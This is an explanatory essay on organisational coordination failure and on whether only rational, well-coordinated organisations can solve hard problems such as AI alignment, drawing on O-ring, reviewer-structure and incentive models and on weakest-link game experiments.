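# Organisational coordination failure and the solving of hard technical problems

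## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A coordination failure occurs when people each act on what they expect of the others, or on part of the information, and the outcome is worse for all of them than one they could have reached by acting together. Economists, psychologists and sociologists study such failures in companies and public agencies. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) go further and claim that only organisations that coordinate well and decide rationally will solve the hardest technical problems, above all making advanced AI safe, and that few or no real organisations do both.

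In an invented example, a company of sixty engineers makes a portable infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, for use in ambulances. The battery engineers switch to a cheaper cell. They know that its voltage sags in the cold, and they say so on page 40 of a specification. The firmware engineers know that the controller restarts if the voltage drops below 3.1 volts, which never happened with the old cell. The test engineers have cut the cold-chamber test from eight hours to one because the pump passed it easily three years in a row. Each group is right about its own part and assumes that somebody would speak up if the parts did not fit. Then a pump in a freezing ambulance restarts halfway through an infusion and delivers the dose again from the beginning. Every engineer wanted a safe pump, and any of them could have worked out the fault from these three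 facts in an afternoon, but none of them knew all three.

### Three versions of the claim

People who argue about the claim tend to switch between versions of very different strength. The strict claim is that only an organisation free of coordination failure and irrational decisions can solve a hard problem. The threshold claim is that an organisation must reach a high standard on a few specific points to solve one, but can be badly run in other respects. The weak claim is that organisational defects lower the chance of solving a hard problem but do not rule it out.

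Let $S$ be the event that an organisation solves the problem, and let $D$ be the amount of defect in the organisation. Under the strict claim, $P(S \mid D) = 0$ for every $D > 0$. Under the threshold claim, some points each have a minimum $t_i$, and $P(S) = 0$ if the organisation's standard $q_i$ on any one of them is below $t_i$. Under the weak claim, $P(S \mid D)$ falls as $D$ rises but never reaches zero.

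One clear counterexample would refute the strict claim. It would have to involve a hard problem, a solution that worked, and an organisation that had serious defects while it was doing the work. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is an obvious candidate. Defenders of the claim could say afterwards that any problem a flawed organisation solved cannot have been so hard. To rule out that reply, one has to define "hard" before looking at who succeeded.

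The threshold claim is a different claim for each list of points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, gives one such list in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in 2017. An organisation that solved a hard problem while falling short on a listed point would refute only that list. A list drawn up after studying successful organisations has little value until someone has tested it on new cases.

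The weak claim can be tested only by comparing organisations that faced similar problems with similar resources but differed in how well they worked. Failures alone are weaker evidence than they seem. If 95 in 100 organisations have serious defects that make no difference to their results, about 95 in 100 failed projects will still come from defective organisations, and so will about 95 in 100 successful ones. A collection of accident reports is therefore compatible with all three versions of the claim, and with the view that organisation does not matter. Even a good comparison can mislead, because a rich company can afford both better managers and better engineers, and because people remember a successful project as better run than it was.

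### Coordination, incentives and limited attention

The pump company failed because its people each acted on part of the information. Coordination also fails when everyone has the information but expects the wrong thing of the others. For example, two teams would both gain from a new file format if they switched together, but each expects the other to keep the old one, so both keep it, possibly for years. Neither team would have to sacrifice anything to fix this. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas and colleagues (2014) distinguish this kind of problem from altruism, in which one person gives something up to benefit another. Most research on cooperation has focused on altruism. They argue that common knowledge helps people coordinate. Something is common knowledge when A knows it, B knows it, A knows that B knows it, and so on without end. If both team leaders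 read the same memo about the new format, but neither knows that the other has read it, both teams may well keep the old one.

Heath and Staudenmayer (2000), in *Coordination neglect*, argue that motivated people coordinate badly because they rely on their own homemade theories of organising. *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (2010), a blog post on their paper, lists the main symptoms: people overlook how tasks depend on one another, communicate too little because they forget what others do not know, and are bad at translating a problem for someone in another specialism. The habit is also common outside offices. Williams, Lieberman and Amir (2021), in *Perspective neglect*, attribute avoidable queues and crowding to people's failure to think through what others are likely to do.

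In an incentive problem, by contrast, members of the organisation do not want to do what would serve its goal. John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment, gives an example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. A software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on the manager's dashboard, so the developers stop the program from reporting errors. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers are no better off, and more and more faults go unseen over time.

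Under bounded rationality, members want to serve the goal but lack the information, attention or reasoning capacity to do it. For example, a safety board at the pump company might have all three facts somewhere in 900 pages but only two hours to read them, and so approve the pump in good faith. *A Stupidity-Based Theory of Organizations* (Alvesson and Spicer, 2012) describes an older literature, going back to James March and Herbert Simon in 1958, on the "semi-rational" practices that such limits produce. It separates this literature from work on groupthink and rigid wishful thinking, where the problem is worse than a shortage of attention.

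The quickest way to tell these failures apart is to ask what would have prevented each one. A ten-minute meeting of the three groups would have saved the pump. A meeting would not help with the executive's developers, who already know what they are hiding, and better pay would not help a board that needs another week. Real cases mix the causes. The board may have only two hours because a manager's bonus depends on the launch date. The claim about hard problems depends both on bonuses distorting behaviour and on people who share a goal being unable to coordinate, and evidence for the first is not by itself evidence for the second.

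### What it means to call an organisation irrational

The strict claim also refers to irrational decisions, and it is not obvious that a company can be irrational in the way a person can. In *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations*, the philosopher Daniel Little supposes that organisations have something like beliefs, goals and purposeful action. These depend on what individual people do within particular relations, incentives and practices, so they do not require a group mind. On such a view, an organisation is irrational when the beliefs, plans and actions that its procedures produce fall short of standards that people apply to one another: attention to evidence, consistency, and steps that suit the goal. This can happen even when every member meets those standards. The pump company, for example, certified as safe a device that its engineers' combined knowledge showed to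 be dangerous.

Little finds five differences between a person and an organisation, all to the organisation's disadvantage. A person forms one set of beliefs, whereas an organisation combines the views of departments that use different methods, as when intelligence, military and trade specialists all help assess an international crisis. An organisation also has less autonomy in what it believes, because interested parties inside and outside it influence those beliefs. It can pursue two policies that undermine each other because different offices chose them. Its goals can change quickly as its factions and outside backers gain or lose power. The fifth difference is that a person can at least submit to the discipline of evidence and argument, while Little thinks nothing in an organisation has overriding rational control. Organisations can also struggle to carry out decisions, because the executives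 who decide are only loosely connected to the staff who act.

Little ends with an analogy to Kenneth Arrow's theorem in economics. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule that meets a few mild conditions can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. Little suggests that, similarly, no organisational design can guarantee a high degree of consistency and rationality in a large organisation. He offers neither a proof nor data, and a design that cannot guarantee rational decisions may still lead to them most of the time, or in the one case that matters. Still, if Little is even roughly right, the strict claim becomes awkward to hold, because its defenders must attribute nearly every past success of a large organisation to luck or to an easy problem.

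Starbuck (1983) argues in *Organizations as Action Generators* that organisations act without reflection most of the time, and that their members come up with the problems, threats and opportunities that justify the action. If so, minutes and strategy papers are poor evidence of how a decision came about.

Anyone who calls an organisation irrational must also say which goal they are judging it by. In *Organizational dysfunction* (2017), Little observes that an arrangement which harms the public may suit the people with the power to design it, so an apparent defect can be working as they wish. He also distinguishes failure from dysfunction, which is systemic and lies in an organisation's design and culture. In the Tylenol crisis of 1982, for example, the failure came from an outsider tampering with a painkiller, not from the maker's organisation. He suggests that dysfunctions last unless somebody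 influential can observe the failure, somebody can trace it to its source in the organisation, and the people with power gain by correcting it. Soviet officials could see that collective farms were inefficient and why, but they had no urgent reason to change them.

### What makes a problem hard

A problem that would defeat any single engineer may still be easy for an organisation, if enough people can try enough things. Three questions get at the kind of difficulty that the claim needs:

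1. Can people see a failure and repeat the attempt?
2. Can they divide the work into parts and check each part separately?
3. Can those in charge tell a good solution from a bad one?

In most engineering, people can see failures and try again. Wentworth describes the usual loop as trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and changing it. An organisation that can do this needs little foresight, because it can correct a poor decision in the next trial. The loop breaks if harm takes too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but nobody could have found the damage it did in a laboratory, because that damage took decades of large-scale use to appear. A space probe's failure may be obvious, but nobody can bring the craft back for repairs. Organisations can also break the loop themselves, as the executive with the dashboard did.

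Dividing the work matters because people then don't have to talk to each other. Several mathematicians can each check one step of a long proof, and if every step holds, so does the proof. But the pump had a fault even though each part met its own specification. The fault was in how the parts behaved together, where Heath and Staudenmayer would expect people not to look.

Good solutions are not always easy to tell from bad ones. Anyone can see whether a rocket has reached orbit, but a manager who cannot program will find it much harder to tell a good software engineer from a bad one. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord with two advisers. One warns that a strange powder will explode, and the other promises that the ceremony for making it lets one see distant places. The lord would need a great deal of background knowledge to judge between them, and calling in an expert would help only if he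 could recognise one.

Each answer is a matter of degree, and a better instrument or a cleverer test can change it. But a "no" to any of the questions means the organisation has to make up for the lack of trial and error, a clean division of labour or an obvious result. If all three answers are no, people have to get things right early, share what they know across specialisms, and be led by someone with sound judgement. The strict and threshold claims are most plausible in these cases.

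### Why the claim matters for AI

AI alignment means making AI systems reliably act as their developers or users intend, including when the systems are very capable or unsupervised. It is a problem because a modern system's behaviour comes from an automatic training process that adjusts billions of numbers, not from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general models. If alignment is hard in all three ways, and the threshold claim is true, then good research will not be enough unless it happens inside an organisation that can recognise it and act on it.

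In *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to its case, MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would find a safe way to align superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. It calls this "an organizational and bureaucratic problem, and not just a technical one". In its view, whoever assembled the group would need the expertise to pick out the few people with sound ideas from the many with strong incentives to oversell theirs. The experts would then have to run the organisation, answer to nobody else, and be willing to reject every proposal at first if all were bad. MIRI also argues that developers must solve many of the problems on the "first critical try", with little chance to learn from mistakes.

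Others apply the point to the AI companies themselves. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* asks whether employees will follow the safety procedures that a company designs, go through the motions, or leave for a company with fewer restrictions. Drawing on conversations with researchers and middle managers at AI companies, it argues that they seem to rank organisational adequacy among their top seven priorities, and that anything below the top three will end in catastrophe. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, by a physicist whose former colleagues built missile guidance systems, argues that OpenAI and its rivals fall far short of the standards of that work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with a broad range of human-level abilities.) Samo Burja's *Functional Institutions are the exception*, on the scarcity of good organisations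 in general, argues that some outperform others of their type by orders of magnitude, and that founding a working institution is easier than repairing a broken one. One reader replied that the essay sorely lacked examples, which is a fair complaint about much of the writing on this side.

Yudkowsky does not think good organisation would be enough. Asked in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* whether technical or social difficulties were the main reason for his grim outlook, he said the technical ones, and added that a handful of well-coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building a fatal system soon afterwards. But he does not think alignment is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* he guesses that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The ideas may therefore be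 simple, and the difficulty is in finding them and telling them apart from the many that fail.

Whether alignment is this hard remains in dispute. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reviews a book in which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, compare alignment to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. He finds the comparisons informative but far from decisive. He also doubts their assumption of a clean break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to kill everyone. If capabilities rise more gradually, developers may see many of their failures and be able to try again, which would give a flawed organisation much more room for error.

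## What formal models say about flawed organisations

The best formal case for the strict claim comes from research on why some countries are much richer than others. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) studies work made up of many tasks, where a mistake in any one can sharply reduce the value of the whole. He named the model after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

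### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a project has $n$ steps, and people get step $i$ right with probability $q_i$. If one mistake is enough to ruin the project, and mistakes at different steps are independent of one another, the chance of success is the product of the steps' reliabilities:

$$P(S) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

People who get each step right 99% of the time sound competent. But over 100 steps their chance of success is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, and over 1,000 steps it is about 0.00004. To have a 90% chance over 1,000 steps, they could afford only about one mistake in every 9,500 steps. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the worked examples that follow.)

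In Kremer's version, this product scales the value of a firm's output, and the firm cannot make up for poor work by hiring more people. Kremer calculates that if the quality of work halves at two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%, however good the rest of the work is. Small differences in care also lead to large differences in results. Over 1,000 steps, raising reliability from 0.99 to 0.999 per step raises the chance of success from 0.00004 to 0.37. If important work is like this, Samo Burja's claim that some institutions outperform others by orders of magnitude is not surprising.

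Even so, the O-ring model does not support the strict claim that any defect reduces the chance of success to zero, because a product of positive numbers is never zero. The 100-step project has a 1% mistake rate at every step and still succeeds more than a third of the time. The model is a version of the weak claim, but defects lower the chance of success so steeply that for long projects it comes close to the strict claim in practice.

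How bad the numbers look also depends on definitions. Kremer defines $q$ as the share of the product's maximum value expected to survive a worker's task. A $q$ of 0.95 could describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one whose products are always worth 95% of a perfect one. If 100 workers each reduce the product's value by 1%, it is still worth 37% of the maximum, and the firm can probably sell it. The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. Kremer's example is a waiter, whose work can count as one task with a $q$ of 0.97 or as three (order, food and bill), each with a $q$ of about 0.99. So saying that a problem has a thousand steps means little without saying how reliable people are at each one.

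### Checks, and what disables them

The basic model includes nobody whose job is to catch mistakes. Kremer mentions one exception, an aeroplane with a second pilot as a backup, and notes that this case needs different mathematics. Most organisations that do dangerous work have many such backups.

Take the 100-step project again and add two checks at every step. Each check catches 80% of mistakes, independently of the other.

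1. People make a mistake at a given step with probability 0.01.
2. One check misses the mistake with probability 0.2, so both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
3. An uncorrected mistake therefore remains at a given step with probability 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004.
4. The project succeeds with probability $(1 - 0.0004)^{100}$, or about 0.96.

The chance of success rises from 37% to 96%, even though the workers are no better than before and each inspector misses one mistake in five. Over 1,000 steps, it rises from 0.004% to 67%. An organisation can therefore be far more reliable than any of the people in it, which is a good reason to doubt the strict claim.

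Suppose that one underlying condition sometimes disables both checks. At the pump company, for example, a fixed launch date might shorten the cold-chamber test and also leave the safety board only two hours to read its 900 pages. Say this happens in 30% of the cases where somebody makes a mistake. The mistake always gets through in those cases, and it gets through with probability 0.04, as before, in the other 70%. Both checks therefore miss a mistake with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.328. Each step then leaves an uncorrected mistake with probability 0.01 × 0.328 = 0.00328, and the project succeeds with probability $(1 - 0.00328)^{100}$, or about 0.72. Over 1,000 steps, the shared condition lowers the chance of success from 67% to 4%.

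This is a common-cause failure: several safeguards fail together because one underlying condition disables them all. If $p$ is the chance of a mistake at a step, $m$ the chance that a working check misses it, and $c$ the share of mistakes for which both checks are out of action, then

$$P(S) = \left[1 - p\left(c + (1 - c)m^2\right)\right]^n$$

In the example, $c$ accounts for more than nine tenths of the mistakes that get through. Adding a third check that the same condition disables would raise success only from 72% to 74%, and making both checks perfect whenever they work would do no better. Halving $c$ to 15% would raise success to 83%. A single ordinary check that nothing can disable gives 82%, better than two checks with a shared weakness.

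Dysfunction does most harm when it makes safeguards fail together. A company can do well despite tedious meetings, a bad pay system and two teams doing the same job, provided these defects don't weaken its safeguards. A boss who punishes people for reporting bad news is much more dangerous, because he weakens every safeguard that relies on somebody speaking up. If some version of the threshold claim is true, the independence of safeguards is a good candidate for its list of points.

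The damage also depends on how the disabling condition is distributed among organisations. Suppose that 30% of organisations have no working checks throughout, and the other 70% always have both. The average chance of success is then 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.37, or about 78%, but each organisation's own chance is either 96% or 37%. Its managers may find it hard to tell which, because an organisation with broken checks also finds few mistakes.

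### Trying again

If each attempt at a project has a 37% chance of success and the attempts are independent, three attempts have about a 75% chance of producing at least one success, because the chance that all three fail is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.25. Another attempt can follow a failure only if somebody notices the failure and everyone survives it. If that is true of only half the failures, the chance of success falls to about 52%. The chance is higher than these figures if people learn from their failures, and lower if they repeat a hidden mistake.

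Retrying the whole of a 1,000-step project hardly helps, because three attempts with a 0.00004 chance of success each give a total chance of only about 0.00013. But suppose people can divide the work into ten stages of 100 steps, test each stage separately, and attempt each one up to three times. Each stage then succeeds about 74.5% of the time, and all ten succeed about 5% of the time. That is still poor, but it is more than a thousand times the chance of a single attempt at the whole project, even though people are no more careful. A clean division of labour is so valuable because people can redo a failed stage without repeating the rest of the project.

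Kremer describes a similar arrangement in Rembrandt's workshop. One assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and if the result was acceptable Rembrandt painted the face and hands. Checking the work between stages kept him from wasting time on a spoiled canvas. In Kremer's model the most skilled people also end up at the later stages, where a mistake destroys the most work. However, a space agency with only one probe cannot start over the way a workshop can with a new canvas.

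Some work depends on the best attempt rather than on every attempt. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a later model of the wealth of nations, includes both kinds. In it, problems at any point in a chain of production can cut output substantially, but consumers can easily replace one finished good with another, so national income depends disproportionately on the most productive work. Searching for ideas may be more like choosing among finished goods, because a dozen failed ideas do little harm if the thirteenth works and somebody recognises it. MIRI uses the phrase "first critical try" to argue that at some stage this stops being true of AI. In the arithmetic above, there would then be only one try, so success would depend entirely on the steps and the checks.

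### Reviewers who make mistakes

Organisations also have to decide which ideas to pursue. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares two ways of combining the judgements of fallible people. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer in a chain approves it, whereas in a polyarchy one approval is enough. If each of two reviewers independently approves a project with probability $p$, a hierarchy accepts it with probability $p^2$. A polyarchy accepts it with probability $p + (1 - p)p$, because the second reviewer sees any project the first one rejects.

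Suppose a company receives 50 good proposals and 50 bad ones, and each reviewer approves 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The table shows the average results. Net value is the gain from good projects minus the loss from bad ones.

| | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Net value if each gains or loses 1 | Net value if each good project gains 10 | Net value if each bad project loses 10 |
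|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 15 | 25 | 385 | −110 |
| Hierarchy of two | 32 | 4.5 | 27.5 | 315.5 | −13 |
| Polyarchy of two | 48 | 25.5 | 22.5 | 454.5 | −207 |

The hierarchy rejects more good projects and the polyarchy approves more bad ones, so the better choice depends on which error does more harm. When a bad project loses ten times what a good one gains, even the hierarchy does worse than a company that approves nothing. Adding a third reviewer to the hierarchy would raise its net value to about +12.

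The two structures treat a project differently only when the reviewers disagree. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz therefore suggest asking what projects with split verdicts are worth on average. In the example, 16 good proposals and 21 bad ones get one yes and one no. If a good project gains as much as a bad one loses, the company should reject all 37, as a hierarchy does.

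An organisation working on a hard problem may need two ways of approving proposals. When it is looking for ideas, the worse mistake is to reject one that would have worked, so it helps if a researcher can take a proposal to another manager. It also helps to require several people to agree before an irreversible step, because wrongly approving one does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. An organisation that uses the same procedure for both kinds of decision will probably handle one of them badly.

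Screening works less well when sound ideas are very rare. If only one proposal in 100 is sound, about 7% of the proposals that two reviewers in series approve will be sound. With five reviewers in series, the share rises to about 58%, but they reject two thirds of the sound ideas. This is close to MIRI's worry about picking out the few people with good ideas.

Sah and Stiglitz's answer to this is the most direct formal argument against the strict claim. They combine the two structures, so that a proposal needs the approval of every member of at least one panel. Two panels of two reviewers would approve 87% of good proposals and 17% of bad ones, which beats a single reviewer on both counts. Five panels of five would approve 86% of good proposals and only 1.2% of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz argue that an organisation can build panels out of panels in this way to get as close to perfect decisions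 as it can afford, however fallible its members are, as long as their judgements are better than random. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees and works out how many reviewers are worth paying for.

The result depends on the reviewers being independent, which is a strong assumption. If all 25 learned the subject from the same textbook and the textbook is wrong, they will make the same mistake, and adding more panels will not help. The result also depends on reviewers wanting to choose well, since Sah and Stiglitz deliberately leave incentives out of their model.

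Reviewers may also change their standards to suit the structure. Sah and Stiglitz show that rational reviewers are stricter in a polyarchy, where nobody will recheck what they approve, than in a hierarchy, where somebody will. This can reverse the earlier advice, which assumed fixed standards, that a hierarchy looks better as the share of bad proposals grows. In their worked example, once reviewers adjust their standards, the polyarchy does better whenever fewer than half the proposals are good. Something similar can happen to safety checks. If two inspectors each relax because of the other, and each catches 55% of mistakes instead of 80%, together they catch about 80%, which is no more than one would catch working alone.

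### Warnings that pass through several layers

Sah and Stiglitz assume that people never manage to tell others everything they know. In their model, a reviewer passes on only a yes or a no, without the reasons behind it. More information is lost with every layer of management. Suppose an engineer spots a fatal fault, and each of five layers passes the warning on intact with probability 0.8. The warning reaches the top with probability $0.8^5$, or about 0.33, so the executive will probably never hear of the fault, even though no single manager has behaved very badly.

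When warnings can get lost on the way up, an executive who hears nothing has only weak evidence that all is well. For example, one project in ten might have a fatal fault that someone at the bottom has spotted. If every warning reached the top, an executive who heard nothing about a project could be sure it had no such fault. But if warnings pass through five layers and each layer loses some of them, hearing nothing lowers the probability of a fault only from 10% to about 7%.

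A direct line from the engineer to the executive would help a great deal. If it works 80% of the time and the ordinary chain remains, the warning gets through about 87% of the time. Another remedy is to let people lower down stop the work. If five managers each see the warning first-hand, each acts on it with probability 0.8, and any one can halt the project, they will almost always halt it. But if each would also mistakenly halt a sound project 5% of the time, together they will halt about 23% of sound projects. This is the same choice between hierarchy and polyarchy, applied to stopping a project instead of approving it.

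### When people have reasons not to cooperate

The models discussed so far assume that everyone wants the project to succeed. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015), a survey published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2016, focuses mostly on cases where people want something else. It traces organisational failures to incentive problems or bounded rationality, and pairs a simple model of each mechanism with real cases.

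One of their models concerns who should decide whether to work together. Two divisions of a car maker can either share a common platform (the basic components under several cars) or each design cars for their own market. If both share, they split a total value of $V$ equally. If only one commits to sharing, it gets nothing. Designing separately is worth $v_1$ to one division and $v_2$ to the other, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The divisional managers know these values, but headquarters does not.

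Suppose $V$ is 1.5, $v_1$ is 0.9 and $v_2$ is 0.3. The company would do better with the shared platform, since 1.5 is more than 0.9 + 0.3. But it has an incentive problem, because the manager whose own design is worth 0.9 would get only 0.75 from sharing, so he refuses. Now suppose $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both 0.3. Both managers would gain from sharing, but there will be a coordination failure if each stays out because he expects the other to. Experimenters study this kind of failure with the weakest-link game.

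Headquarters could order both divisions to share. It would then always get $V$, even when separate designs would have been worth more. If the managers decide instead, and don't expect the worst of each other, the average result is $1 + V^3/8$. Headquarters does better by giving the order when $V$ is above $\sqrt{5} - 1$, or about 1.24, and by letting the managers decide when $V$ is lower.

Neither arrangement always leads to the right choice, so the model fits Daniel Little's suspicion that no organisational design can guarantee rational decisions. When $V$ is 1.5, an ideal organisation that always chose correctly would average about 1.52, compared with 1.5 when headquarters gives orders and about 1.42 when the managers act on their own. Whatever the value of $V$, the better of the two arrangements falls short of the ideal by no more than about 6%. The wrong one can do far worse. If $V$ is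 0.2, giving orders loses about four fifths of what the company could have had.

Garicano and Rayo apply the model to the merger of Daimler and Chrysler. A main reason for the merger was that common platforms had made sharing much more valuable to car makers. But the chief executive, Jürgen Schrempp, left Chrysler alone for too long because he feared a reputation as a takeover artist, and top management did not impose common standards. Divisional heads eventually stopped returning calls from headquarters, and the savings never came. Chrysler had been worth about $36 billion before the merger. Daimler later sold 80.1% of it for $7.4 billion, and put slightly more than that into the deal to cover debts and restructuring. The case also shows a gap in the model. The model implies that two divisions left to themselves should do no worse than two separate companies, but Chrysler's managers lost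 much of their drive once powerful Germans were in charge.

In another model, a dangerous organisation can look safe. Suppose a manager gets a bonus if his results reach 100, but the best average he can achieve is 99. His best chance of the bonus is to take a risk that yields exactly 100 almost every year and a disaster otherwise. If the disaster is a loss of 900, he can reach the target with probability 0.999, because 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 900 = 99. The worse the possible disaster, the rarer he can make it, and the better his record looks in the meantime. The insurer AIG took this kind of risk by selling protection against bond defaults, and collapsed in the financial crisis. In July 2007 its regulator had called the credit risk in the unit that sold the protection moderate, partly because the unit had never had a credit loss on its derivatives. An organisation like this cannot rely on retries,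 since its first visible failure may destroy it.

A warning may also fail because nobody at the top wants it. Garicano and Rayo model a boss and a subordinate who want the same thing. The subordinate can hide evidence but not distort it. If outsiders can punish the boss for continuing after bad news, but not for continuing in ignorance, a boss whose reward for finishing the project is large enough prefers not to ask. Five layers of management that passed on information perfectly would not help in that case. Garicano and Rayo suggest either making sure that outsiders learn the facts anyway or shielding the boss from the consequences of knowing, so that punishment no longer depends on what the boss knows.

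Good incentives would not prevent every failure in the survey. Barron and Powell, in a review also titled *Why Organizations Fail*, point to a model in which everyone shares the same goal but the wrong people make the most important decisions. Garicano and Rayo's case is the Spanish savings banks, where political appointments gave posts to people who lacked the skills for them. A financial collapse followed, beginning in 2008.

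### What the models cannot show

These models show that the strict claim does not follow from its premises, but they cannot show which model fits a given problem. A defender of the strict claim could accept every equation above and reply that alignment involves thousands of steps, that the checks all share one weakness, and that there is only one try. Answering that reply would require knowledge of alignment itself. The equations only show how much the conclusion depends on each of these three points.

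Explaining past events with a model is also too easy. Garicano and Rayo warn that hindsight can make bad luck look like predictable failure, that failed companies may differ from others in many ways, and that authors can pick cases to suit their theories. They partly address this by applying their framework to the ten largest bankruptcies in the United States, but still call their cases "parables" and not direct evidence of causes. Kremer lists ten patterns that fit his model, such as larger firms in richer countries. He says that each may have other causes, but thinks that together they support the model.

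The models also start from an existing list of steps or proposals. The fault in the company's pump lay between the parts and was on nobody's list, so the pump would still have passed two independent checks on each part. When nobody yet understands a problem, much of the work is finding out what the steps are, and a formula that multiplies the reliabilities of known steps leaves that work out.

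## Laboratory experiments on groups

In the model of the two car divisions, sharing could fail simply because each manager expected the other not to take part. Economists reproduce this failure with the weakest-link game, in which a group does only as well as its least committed member. The game has no conflicting interests, lost warnings or difficult engineering, so none of these can explain a bad result.

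### A game that everyone could win

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates to choose a whole number from 1 to 7, each without talking to the others. The number stands for effort. In each round, a player's pay in dollars depended on the player's own effort $e_i$ and on the lowest effort in the group:

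$$\text{pay}_i = 0.20 \times \min(e_1, \dots, e_n) - 0.10 \times e_i + 0.60$$

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. When everyone chooses the same number, nobody gains by changing alone, so each of the seven numbers is a Nash equilibrium. All players prefer the equilibrium at 7.

Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, thought these experiments might be the cleanest evidence on coordination then available. The students' choices varied widely at first but fell quickly, and by the tenth round 72% of the students chose 1. In all seven of these groups, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third.

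The students had read the pay table correctly. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, 84% chose 7 at once and 96% did so by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds. Crawford concludes that uncertainty about what the others would do caused the low choices.

This uncertainty grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then better only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50%. With one partner, the player needs to be 50% confident that the partner will choose 7. With 14 others, the player needs to be about 95% confident in each of them, because $0.95^{14}$ is about 0.49. A player can therefore be fairly confident in each of the others and still sensibly choose 1.

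*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collects results from several studies that used versions of the same game. The table shows each group's lowest choice in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Groups whose lowest choice was 7 | Groups whose lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
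| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Pairs did well only when they stayed together. When Van Huyck and his co-authors gave some students a new partner every round, the students' choices showed no clear trend. A student with a fixed partner can gain overall by choosing 7 at a loss for a round or two, because the partner may follow.

The collapse also depends on the weakest link setting everybody's pay. In a companion experiment with groups of nine, pay depended on the group's median choice and on how close each player came to it. According to Crawford, these groups did not sink to the bottom but settled, almost without exception, on the first round's median. One hesitant member could not ruin the result, but a group that began at a mediocre level stayed there. It therefore matters a great deal to an organisation whether one poor performer can ruin a project,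 as in Kremer's chain of tasks, or whether the project can tolerate a few.

### Ways out of the trap

Some large companies coordinate well, so something must be missing from the game. Weber suspected it was history, since most large organisations began small. He started with two players, who nearly always reached 7, and added others on a fixed schedule, almost always one at a time, until there were 12. In nine sessions the newcomers saw the lowest choice from every earlier round, and everybody knew they had seen it. In three sessions the newcomers saw no earlier results. Another five groups had 12 members from the start.

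All five groups that started with 12 members fell to 1. All three groups with uninformed newcomers had also fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three were still at 7 when they reached 12 members, three had fallen part of the way, and three had fallen to 1. Slow growth with informed newcomers therefore helped, but not reliably. The sample is also small, and with each session counted as one observation, the difference between the informed groups and those that started with 12 members is significant only at the 10% level.

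In one group, the lowest choice had dropped by one when new members joined, so members came to expect a drop with each newcomer and lowered their choices in advance. In a related experiment that Weber describes, four players acted as managers and decided how fast their groups should grow. All four expanded their groups too fast and saw the lowest choice fall. Two of them then started again more slowly and reached 12 members with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

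None of this helps a group that is already large and stuck. Brandts and Cooper (2004) studied stuck groups in *A Change Would Do You Good*, using "firms" of four students. Each student chose how many of 40 weekly hours to work hard, in steps of ten, and received a bonus that depended on the lowest choice in the firm. The bonus was small for the first ten rounds. Moving from 0 hours to 10 would reduce a student's pay by 50 units whatever the others did, and would leave the student only 10 units ahead if all three colleagues moved too. The move was therefore worth trying only for a student at least 94% sure that each colleague would also move. By round ten, 45 of the 58 firms had a lowest choice of zero.

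Raising the bonus helped many of the stuck firms recover. Of 38 firms that were at zero and then received a higher bonus, 15 had all four members at the full 40 hours ten rounds later, while 11 were still at zero. Firms whose bonus stayed the same did not improve. Surprisingly, given the pay tables, a larger rise was no more effective. The largest rise brought 7 of 24 stuck firms to full effort, and the two smaller ones brought 8 of 14. Brandts and Cooper argue that the rise worked mainly as a signal. All four members saw it at the same time, and each could expect the others to take it as a cue to try again.

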